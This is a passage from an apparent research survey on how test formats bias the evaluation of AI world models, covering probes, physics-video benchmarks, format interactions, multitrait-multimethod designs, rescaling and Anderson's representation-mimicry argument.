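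Ratios don't remove every effect of the camera. Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQ2QBench*, point out that a ball and the distance it falls both look smaller as the ball drifts away from the camera. If its distance from the camera grows from 1.10 to 1.20 units between two measurements, a true ratio of 4 appears as 4 × 1.10/1.20, or 3.67. Their method for estimating depth reduced the average error in depth ratios from 12.5% to 4.6% on motion-capture recordings.

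Cui and colleagues also use a different scoring rule, P = exp(−|ln(R/R*)|), where R is the measured ratio and R* is the one the law predicts. A ratio that is too large or too small by a factor of 1.5 scores 0.67. Under the pendulum rule from Gao and colleagues, the overestimate would score 0.29 and the underestimate 0.38, so that rule penalises overestimates more, as VSI-Bench's does. A ratio 24% too small scores 0.76 under Cui and colleagues' rule and 0.45 under the pendulum rule, so an average of 57.76 on one benchmark can't be compared with an average on another that uses a different rule.

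*PhysQ2QBench* tests the same kinds of scene at several levels, from whether a ball falls at all to whether two balls' falling times have the right ratio. This helps to separate errors in physics from errors caused by a difficult scene. Scores for relations between objects were lower than scores for a single object in 42 of 48 comparisons. In about three quarters of videos by Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3, objects in the same scene behaved more alike than physical law predicts. The median video showed 17% of the predicted contrast between objects for MiniMax-H3 and 33% for Seedance. This pattern would fit generators that give every pendulum a typical swing, whatever its length. Such a generator could get full marks for a single pendulum with a steady period.

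### Using another model as judge

Measurement works only for quantities that a program can extract from the video. A language model can judge almost any scene, but the scores it gives depend on its own knowledge of physics. Gao and colleagues report that in an earlier test, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos but only 64.6% of those about physics. *PVBench* (2026) also criticises coarse judgements by language models and measures individual objects instead.

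Gao and colleagues compared both approaches with human ratings. Across 917 pairs of videos of the same task, their measurements matched a human rater's ranking, including ties, 51.6% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B, which judged physical correctness directly from 24 frames, matched it 43.4% of the time. Human raters matched each other only 56.6% of the time, so the measurements come close to the human level, but human judgement is an uncertain standard. On 480 animations with correct physics, the measurements gave an average score of 97.5. This is good evidence that the formulas work, though clean 2D animations are much easier to track than generated footage.

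Judges can be reliable on narrower questions. In *PhysQ2QBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the reference score exactly in 95.3% of cases when judging qualitative facts, such as which of two objects landed first. The judge was also a different model, so the narrower questions may not explain all of the improvement. A judge of this kind favours generators whose errors are hard to see, because it can recognise that the lower ball landed first but may miss that a fall took 20% too long.

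### Probing a learned simulator

A probe avoids the rendering problem by reading the state before the model draws it. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong so that agents could train inside them. IRIS compresses each picture into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND produces the next picture by gradually removing noise. Zhang took the true object positions from the console's memory for 10,000 frames of each game.

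The table gives the R² of the best layer for Breakout.

| Readout | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |

IRIS beats DIAMOND on the ball's horizontal position with a linear probe, but the two tie with a nonlinear one. The choice of probe matters much more in single layers. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, R² for the ball's horizontal position was −0.27 with a linear probe and 0.91 with a nonlinear one. Zhang attributes this to connections that bypass the middle of the network and mix image details with more abstract information. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95, so the architecture alone can't be responsible.

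Some of the gap may come from overfitting. When Zhang shuffled the labels, leaving nothing to learn, R² was about −0.5. A stronger penalty on large weights would have brought this close to 0, so a score of −0.27 may partly reflect too weak a penalty. The same applies to the low pixel scores. A small nonlinear network could probably find the ball in the raw picture too, so the nonlinear score of 0.91 can't be attributed to the simulator without that baseline. The paddle doesn't require this test because a linear probe already reads it almost perfectly from the pixels.

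IRIS's transformer adds very little to these scores. A linear probe predicts the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83 from the component that compresses the picture, and 0.85 from the best transformer layer. The small gain may reflect the choice of target more than the transformer. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going, and predicting the next frame requires both. Zhang acknowledges that probes of single frames may miss information about time. Probing for the ball's velocity would test more directly whether IRIS has learned how the game changes.

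To test whether IRIS uses these positions, Zhang added the probe's direction to the activations in increasing amounts and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. The correlation between the size of the edit and the size of the change was at least 0.96. But larger edits in almost any direction would probably cause larger changes. The Othello experiments were more convincing because they checked whether the network's moves became legal on the edited board. An equivalent test of IRIS would shift the ball's represented position to the left and check whether the ball appears there in the next picture.

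Scoring by the size of the change also favours features that affect a large part of the picture. An edit to the paddle's position changed the predictions about 16 times as much as an equally large edit to the ball's. Of the tokens replaced one at a time, the one covering the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a simulator could stop tracking it with little effect on this measure, even though a player who did the same would soon lose the game.

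## How to detect and correct format bias

The table lists one scoring rule from each of the nine cases, along with the representation the rule favours, the one it puts at a disadvantage, and the check that exposed the difference.

| Case | What is scored | Favours | Penalises | Check that exposed this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | A linear probe's labels for each square (black, white or empty) | Disc colour stored directly | Disc ownership and turn stored separately | Relabelling discs as "mine" and "yours" |
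| Locations of places | Pooled R² for latitude and longitude | Places sorted by country | Accurate local layouts with misplaced countries | A predictor that knows only each place's country |
| Image encoders | A linear probe's R² for object positions | Positions that a weighted sum can recover, learned or not | Positions or angles stored along a curve | The same probe on random networks; recoding angles as points on a circle |
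| Manhattan street map | Whether routes to the same intersection allow the same continuations | Street connections, with a strong signal for the taxi's position | A correct map with a position signal that fades on long rides | Reading the taxi's position from the activations |
| Newton's laws | Answers after retraining on a few examples | Knowledge that a few examples can bring out | Knowledge that retraining damages | A linear probe on the network before retraining |
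| VSI-Bench | The average of eight tasks, three of them in metric units | Order and direction, plus typical sizes | Well-proportioned maps at the wrong scale | Scoring imaginary systems with known maps; training a model without the video |
| One question in several formats | The chosen option | Rough estimates | Exact knowledge, which scores no more than a near miss | Asking for the answer without options |
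| Drawn floor plans | Doors that appear in both the drawn and the true plan | Door graphs | Correct distances with a wrong door | Marking the same drawings by distance |
| Video models | Overlap between a generated video and a recording | The filmed outcome, seen by a still camera | Plausible motion that starts late or has a moving camera | Rewriting the prompts to keep the camera still |

Most of these checks either change part of the test's format or use a system whose contents are known. Researchers can develop both approaches into general methods.

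### Crossing models with formats

A matched-format comparison can also measure, in points, how much the format affects scores. Suppose model A scores 80 on multiple-choice questions about a set of flats and 50 when it draws maps of them, while model B scores 60 on the questions and 65 on the maps.

| Model | Multiple choice | Map drawing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 65 | −5 |

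When asked to draw maps, model A loses 30 points and model B gains 5. The difference between these changes, 30 − (−5) = 35 points, is the interaction between model and format. If drawing maps were simply harder, both models would lose about the same number of points.

The interaction can be much larger than the overall difference between the models. The four scores average 63.75. A's average is 1.25 points higher than this and the multiple-choice average is 6.25 points higher, so if the two effects added up, A would score 71.25 on multiple choice. It actually scores 8.75 points more, and the other three scores also differ from their predictions by 8.75 points. The interaction accounts for 65% of the variation among the four scores (measured by sums of squares), the difference between formats for 33%, and the difference between models for about 1%.

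Small tests can produce an interaction by chance. If each format has 100 items marked right or wrong, the interaction has a standard error of about 9 points, so an interaction of 35 points is very unlikely to be chance. With 25 items, the standard error is about 19 points, and the same result could be chance. On 1,400 photograph questions from Wasi and colleagues, the interaction between InternVL3.5-72B and GPT-5-mini is 18 points with a standard error of less than 3, so it is unlikely to be chance.

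### Format bias or answering skill?

The 35 points could have several causes. A may store the layouts as a list of relations, which makes multiple-choice questions easy and a map hard to construct. That would be format bias only if A and B hold the same information. Alternatively, A may know less than B and do well on multiple choice by eliminating options. Or A may be bad at drawing, and would draw a poor plan even if given all the coordinates. Such a lack of answering skill lowers scores on any subject, however the model stores its spatial knowledge. The four scores would be the same in all three cases.

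A control task can isolate a model's skill at answering in the required format. The tester gives model A the coordinates as text and asks for the drawing. If A still scores about 50, it has trouble drawing. If it scores 95, it can draw, but the tester still has to find out whether A lacks the information or holds it in a form that is hard to turn into a drawing.

The study of coloured cubes included a control of this kind. Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 3.0% of objects in the 3D pictures, and for 52.4% when the same cubes appeared as separate flat tiles. Treating gold and yellow as one colour raised the score to 89.8% on the tiles but only to 6.0% on the 3D pictures. The model could therefore count colours and write out the answer in the required form, so its main difficulty was with the 3D pictures. The tiles also removed hidden faces and the need to combine two views, so the control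 doesn't show which of these caused the difficulty.

### Several kinds of knowledge, several methods

Psychologists have long had a more general version of this control. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait, which is what the tester wants to measure, and a method of measuring it. To separate the two, a researcher must measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and then correlate all the scores across the people tested.

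A study of world models would test models instead of people. The traits could be knowledge of distances and knowledge of connections, and the methods could be multiple choice and map drawing. The table applies three correlations from Campbell and Fiske's invented example to this case.

| What the two scores share | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | Distances by multiple choice, distances by drawing | 0.57 |
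| Format only | Distances by multiple choice, connections by multiple choice | 0.51 |
| Neither | Distances by multiple choice, connections by drawing | 0.22 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Scores that share only the trait should correlate clearly above zero, more strongly than scores that share nothing, and more strongly than scores that share only the method. The pattern of correlations between traits should also be the same whichever methods the tester uses. The example meets the third requirement only narrowly, with a correlation of 0.57 for scores that share only the trait and 0.51 for scores that share only the method. If the tests are equally reliable, the difference between 0.51 and 0.22 indicates how much a shared format adds to the correlation.

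Real data often did worse. In one set of results on laboratory animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when researchers measured both with an activity wheel. This was about as high as the correlation between repeated wheel measurements of the same drive (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst). Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box, where an animal has to overcome a barrier to reach food. Much of the wheel score therefore reflected the measurement method.

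Spatial tests would benefit from measuring a trait that requires no knowledge of the layout, such as the ability to copy a plan from written coordinates. If scores for drawn maps and copied plans correlate strongly across models, drawing skill probably explains much of the map score. The tester also has to decide what counts as method. Campbell and Fiske note that a response habit one tester wants to exclude can be the trait another wants to measure. A company that needs floor plans, for example, would want to measure drawing skill.

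Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether two benchmarks rank models more similarly if they share a concept or a score format. Sharing either one predicted more similar rankings, but the coefficient was larger for format (0.275) than for concept (0.138). When they reduced format to two categories, benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

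This is good evidence that format affects rankings, but we can infer little from it about how much format would affect spatial tests. None of the concepts was spatial, and the benchmarks didn't cover every concept in every format. For example, most of the free-response refusal benchmarks used a language model as judge, so concept and format are hard to separate there. Desai and colleagues also didn't correct for general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks at once. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a model that could help, in which each item's score depends on a general factor and on an unrelated factor specific to its benchmark. A spatial study could replace the benchmark factors with one factor per format.

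*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), another recent proposal, is a poor fit for maps. It restricts its version of the design to answers whose meaning changes gradually with the wording, and excludes arithmetic and code. Written maps have the same problem as code, because changing one digit can move a room across the flat.

### Variance components

A study that tests every model on every kind of knowledge in every format can also split the variance in its scores into components. One component reflects how models differ in what they know, whatever the format. A model-by-format component reflects skills, such as drawing, that help with every kind of knowledge in one format. A three-way component shows how much a format changes a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Format bias can contribute to the last two components.

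*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied this method to AI models' expressed preferences. The study presented 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, to eight models in five prompt formats, five times each. Three models gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers five. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 12.4% held across formats and 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome.

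Measurements can show some dependence on format even when none exists. On artificial data with no format effect, 5% of the results exceeded 36.5%. The measured 87.6% is far above this, but a spatial study would need to run the same comparison before interpreting its own figure.

The components also indicate how many formats a study needs. If V_mk is the variance in models' profiles of knowledge that holds across formats, V_mfk the three-way component and V_e the remaining noise, the reliability of the profiles is

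G = V_mk / (V_mk + V_mfk/n_f + V_e/(n_f·n_r))

where n_f is the number of formats and n_r the number of repeats. In Hung's study, where outcomes take the place of kinds of knowledge, five formats gave a reliability of 0.35, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38.

A model's knowledge of a real flat may well depend less on the format than its stated preference about shutdown does, because questions about the flat have correct answers. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), three ways of prompting language models accounted for little of the variance, even counting their interactions with the model. But those prompts probably differed from each other less than a multiple-choice question does from a drawing, so the size of a format effect has to be measured for each kind of test.

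### Reference systems

Correlations and variance components still leave open whether two models hold the same information. A reference system avoids this problem because its builder knows what it holds. A direct test for format bias would work as follows:

1. Build two systems that hold the same layouts in different forms, for example as coordinates and as pictures.
2. Confirm that they hold the same information, by converting each form into the other without loss.
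3. Run both through the test, with the same procedure for producing answers as far as possible.
4. Compare the scores. Any difference beyond chance comes from the format.

The small flat in the introduction is an example on paper, where the linear probe's bias against the picture was 0.67.

For probes, a researcher can create the second system by applying a reversible transformation to the first system's activations, as Lee and Kondor did with random changes of coordinates. This takes very little work, but it can't be used to test answers to questions, because the rest of the network wouldn't process the transformed activations correctly unless the researcher also changed the weights that take them as input.

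Another option is to train a small network so that its representation is known. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, two directions held 99.57% of the variance in the network trained with weight decay and about 25% in the random one. This let them check that their new scores responded to how strongly the positions dominated the activations.

A compiler can also turn a written program into network weights, so the builder knows which activations hold each variable. One compiled network could store an Othello board as "black" and "white", and another could store it as "mine" and "yours". But compiled networks may be tidier than trained ones, in which many features can overlap in the same activations, so a probe that works on a compiled network could still fail on a trained one.

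Most reference systems in the nine cases have either all the knowledge being tested or almost none of it. Vafa and colleagues' oracle receives the true state of each orbit, while random networks have learned nothing. These systems set upper and lower limits for a score, but they can't show whether two systems with the same knowledge in different forms would score the same.

### Rescaling between floor and ceiling

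Once a tester has found a format bias, the simplest correction is to put the formats on a common scale. The floor is the score without the knowledge being tested, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could reasonably expect. The rescaled score is

100 × (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 25 for multiple choice and 0 for map drawing, and the ceilings are 90 and 70.

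| Model | Multiple choice | Map drawing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.6 | 71.4 | 13.2 |
| B | 53.8 | 92.9 | −39.0 |

A now leads by 31 points on multiple choice, up from 20, and B leads by 21 on map drawing, up from 15, so the interaction has grown from 35 points to 52. Rescaling can't remove it, because A is ahead in one format and B in the other, and stretching or shifting a scale never changes the order of the models.

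Rescaling can remove an interaction if one model leads in both formats. If scores range over 60 points in one format and 30 in the other, leads of 20 and 10 points are both a third of the range, so the raw interaction of 10 points reflects only the difference in scale. On the photograph questions, rescaling instead increases the interaction between InternVL3.5-72B and GPT-5-mini from 18 to 28 points, when the floors are 25 and 0 and the ceilings are people's scores.

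The corrected score also depends on the choice of floor. Many leaderboards use random guessing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that four of the six benchmarks in one of its studies subtract a chance level of one over the number of options. Brown and colleagues' blind tests on VSI-Bench provide two other floors. Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on multiple-choice questions and 24.0 on numerical ones before training, and 39.1 and 46.0 after learning the patterns in the test questions. With a ceiling of 100, a model that scores 60 in both formats has corrected scores of 46 on multiple-choice questions and 47 on numerical ones with the untrained floors, but 34 and 26 with the trained floors.

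Using human scores as the ceiling can be just as awkward. If scores on VSI-Bench's absolute-distance task were rescaled so that the constant answer scored 0 and people scored 100, the specialised 2026 model would score 225.

### Marking what equivalent representations share

A tester can write a marking rule that ignores arbitrary differences between representations, instead of adjusting scores afterwards. The distance rule for drawn maps and the same-state scores in the Newton tests are examples.

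This removes a bias at its source, but the tester has to decide which representations count as equivalent. Ignoring scale is fair to a model that was never told how large a room is, but wrong for a robot that has to know whether a sofa fits through a door. A broad rule can also leave very little to score. For the small flat, the coordinates and the picture contain the same information. If the rule also has to treat the door graph as equivalent, only the doors can be scored, and if it has to include the relation list as well, only the room names can be.

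### Practice in the answer format

If answering skill causes the interaction, practice should make the interaction smaller. Suppose both models practise drawing plans from written coordinates before the test, and A's map score rises from 50 to 62 while B's rises from 65 to 67. The interaction falls from 35 to 25 points, so poor drawing may account for about 10 of the original 35 points.

Practice can teach more than the format, though. A model that practises on real flats may learn that bathrooms are usually small and open off the hall. One control is to have the model practise on plans with randomly arranged rooms, which teach drawing but not typical layouts. Another is to test a copy of the model after practice without photographs. If this blind score rises, some of the gain with photographs may also come from learning typical layouts. Brown and colleagues ran a blind test of this kind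 on VSI-Bench.

The lightest form of practice is a few worked examples in the prompt, which leave the network's weights unchanged. Desai and colleagues gave no examples and compared their model rankings with those of HELM, a large benchmark study that did. The rank correlation averaged 0.25 on four benchmarks that required free-form answers to match a label exactly, and 0.74 on the other ten. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the figures are rough, but they fit the idea that examples matter most when a model must produce an answer in an exact form.

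Heavier practice can damage or add to a model's knowledge, as retraining may have done in the Newton tests. Testing a model after several fixed amounts of practice would show whether it quickly learns how to answer or gradually learns the subject.

### Reporting a profile

A tester can also leave the interaction in place and report each format separately. A scores 80 on multiple choice and 50 on maps, while B scores 60 and 65. Users can then see that A is the better choice for answering questions and B for maps.

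A single average hides this and depends on its weights. With equal weights, A leads 65 to 62.5, but it leads only if multiple choice counts for more than 43% of the total. The right weight depends on what the user wants to do, not on any fact about the two models.

A profile doesn't show why the scores differ, so it works best alongside the other methods. The next table compares what the methods require and shows which ones researchers have tried on tests of spatial or physical world models.

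| Method | Main cost | Tried on world-model tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Same items in several formats | Writing and marking each item more than once | Yes, for questions about photographs and cubes |
| Several traits by several methods, or variance components | 20 models, 3 kinds of knowledge, 3 formats, 100 items and 5 repeats need 90,000 answers; Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 GPU-hours | Apparently not as a fully crossed study |
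| Reference systems | Building them, and checking that results carry over to large models | Partly: random networks, oracles and small trained networks, but apparently not compiled ones |
| Rescaling | Measuring a floor and a ceiling for each format | Yes within single tests, such as floor plans; apparently not to compare formats on the same items |
| Marking what equivalent representations share | Losing credit for knowledge that the rule ignores | Yes, for street maps, retraining tests and object maps |
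| Practice with a control | Training, and the risk of changing what the model knows | Partly: training with a blind control, but apparently not practice in the format alone |
| Profile | No single ranking, and more scores to explain | Partly: some tests list scores by task or by format |

### Anderson's mimicry argument

Even a perfect set of behavioural tests may not identify which representation a system uses. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone couldn't settle the question, because different representations can produce the same behaviour if the processes that use them also differ.

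The argument divides a system into three steps. An encoding E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a process T transforms this representation, and a decoding D turns the result into a response, D(T(E(S))). Suppose a function f converts every representation in this system into one of another kind, and a computable inverse f⁻¹ converts it back. A second system can then use

- E\* = f∘E, which encodes the stimulus in the new form,
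- T\* = f∘T∘f⁻¹, which converts back, applies the old process and converts again,
- D\* = D∘f⁻¹, which converts back before responding.

The conversions cancel out, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus. For the small flat, a system that stores the picture can convert it to coordinates, calculate that the kitchen and the study are 5 metres apart, and give the same answer as a system that stores coordinates. A system that stores only the door graph can't do this, because no function can recover distances from the graph. Behaviour can therefore still show that a system lacks information.

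Anderson applied this to experiments in which people see a rotated letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. One model stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros and turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. The other stores a list of lines and their angles to the letter's axis, and changes the angles in steps of the same size. If a step takes the same time in both models, they predict the same answers and response times.

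The second system generally has to do extra conversions, so it must work faster to match the first system's response times. Anderson allowed this because too little was known about the brain to rule it out. Under his argument, simplicity and efficiency can still be reasons to prefer one theory. Researchers can also test and reject a specific combination of representation and process, which Anderson considered a more useful goal than choosing between pictures and propositions in general.

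### Replies to Anderson

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth objected to the assumption that an invertible function always links the states of rival theories. If one system's images lose detail that another system's propositions keep, no such function exists, and the two can behave differently. Hayes-Roth also argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

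The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn agreed that a representation can be tested only together with a process, but thought evidence could still distinguish between such pairs. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn's main source of evidence was relative complexity. If a theory needs more steps for one task than for another, people should find that task harder or slower. Anderson's fast conversions could reproduce this pattern too, so Pylyshyn wanted independent evidence about which operations are basic to the mind. A basic operation shouldn't change with what a person believes or wants. With a fixed list of such operations, a theorist can't add a fast conversion just to fit the data.

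The argument about imagery continued for decades. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002), who defended picture-like images, considered knowledge about the brain crucial for settling it. Anderson had also thought that direct observation of the brain could settle it in principle, but that the evidence of the time was far from sufficient.

### What activations add

Researchers know more about the workings of neural networks than of brains, because they designed the networks' basic operations and can record every activation. When a network has to answer at once, converting between formats uses some of its limited number of layers. A network that stores pictures may therefore fail a question that a network that stores coordinates can answer, even though the pictures contain the answer. Anderson's imitation works only if the network has enough computation left to carry it out.

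Lee and Kondor's theorem restricts imitation further. Anderson's f can be any one-to-one function with a computable inverse, but between the final layers of two networks with identical output scores, f must be affine, so linear probes can read the same things from both. An approximate version of the theorem shows that nearly identical scores imply nearly linear agreement, with an error that depends on the output layer's weights. But identical output scores are a much stronger condition than identical benchmark answers, and the two networks could still represent the same flat very differently in earlier layers.

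Researchers can also edit the activations. To swap the kitchen and the hall in the small flat, ignoring the doors, an experimenter has to change two numbers in the coordinates but 24 in the picture. Two systems that give the same answers can therefore react differently to the same kind of small edit. This evidence holds only if the edits are limited. If any function is allowed, an experimenter can translate the two-number edit into the 24-number one, and the systems behave alike again. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem when they allowed unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms. Researchers who draw conclusions from activations therefore need to state a limit on probes and edits, just as Pylyshyn's reply needed a fixed list of basic operations.
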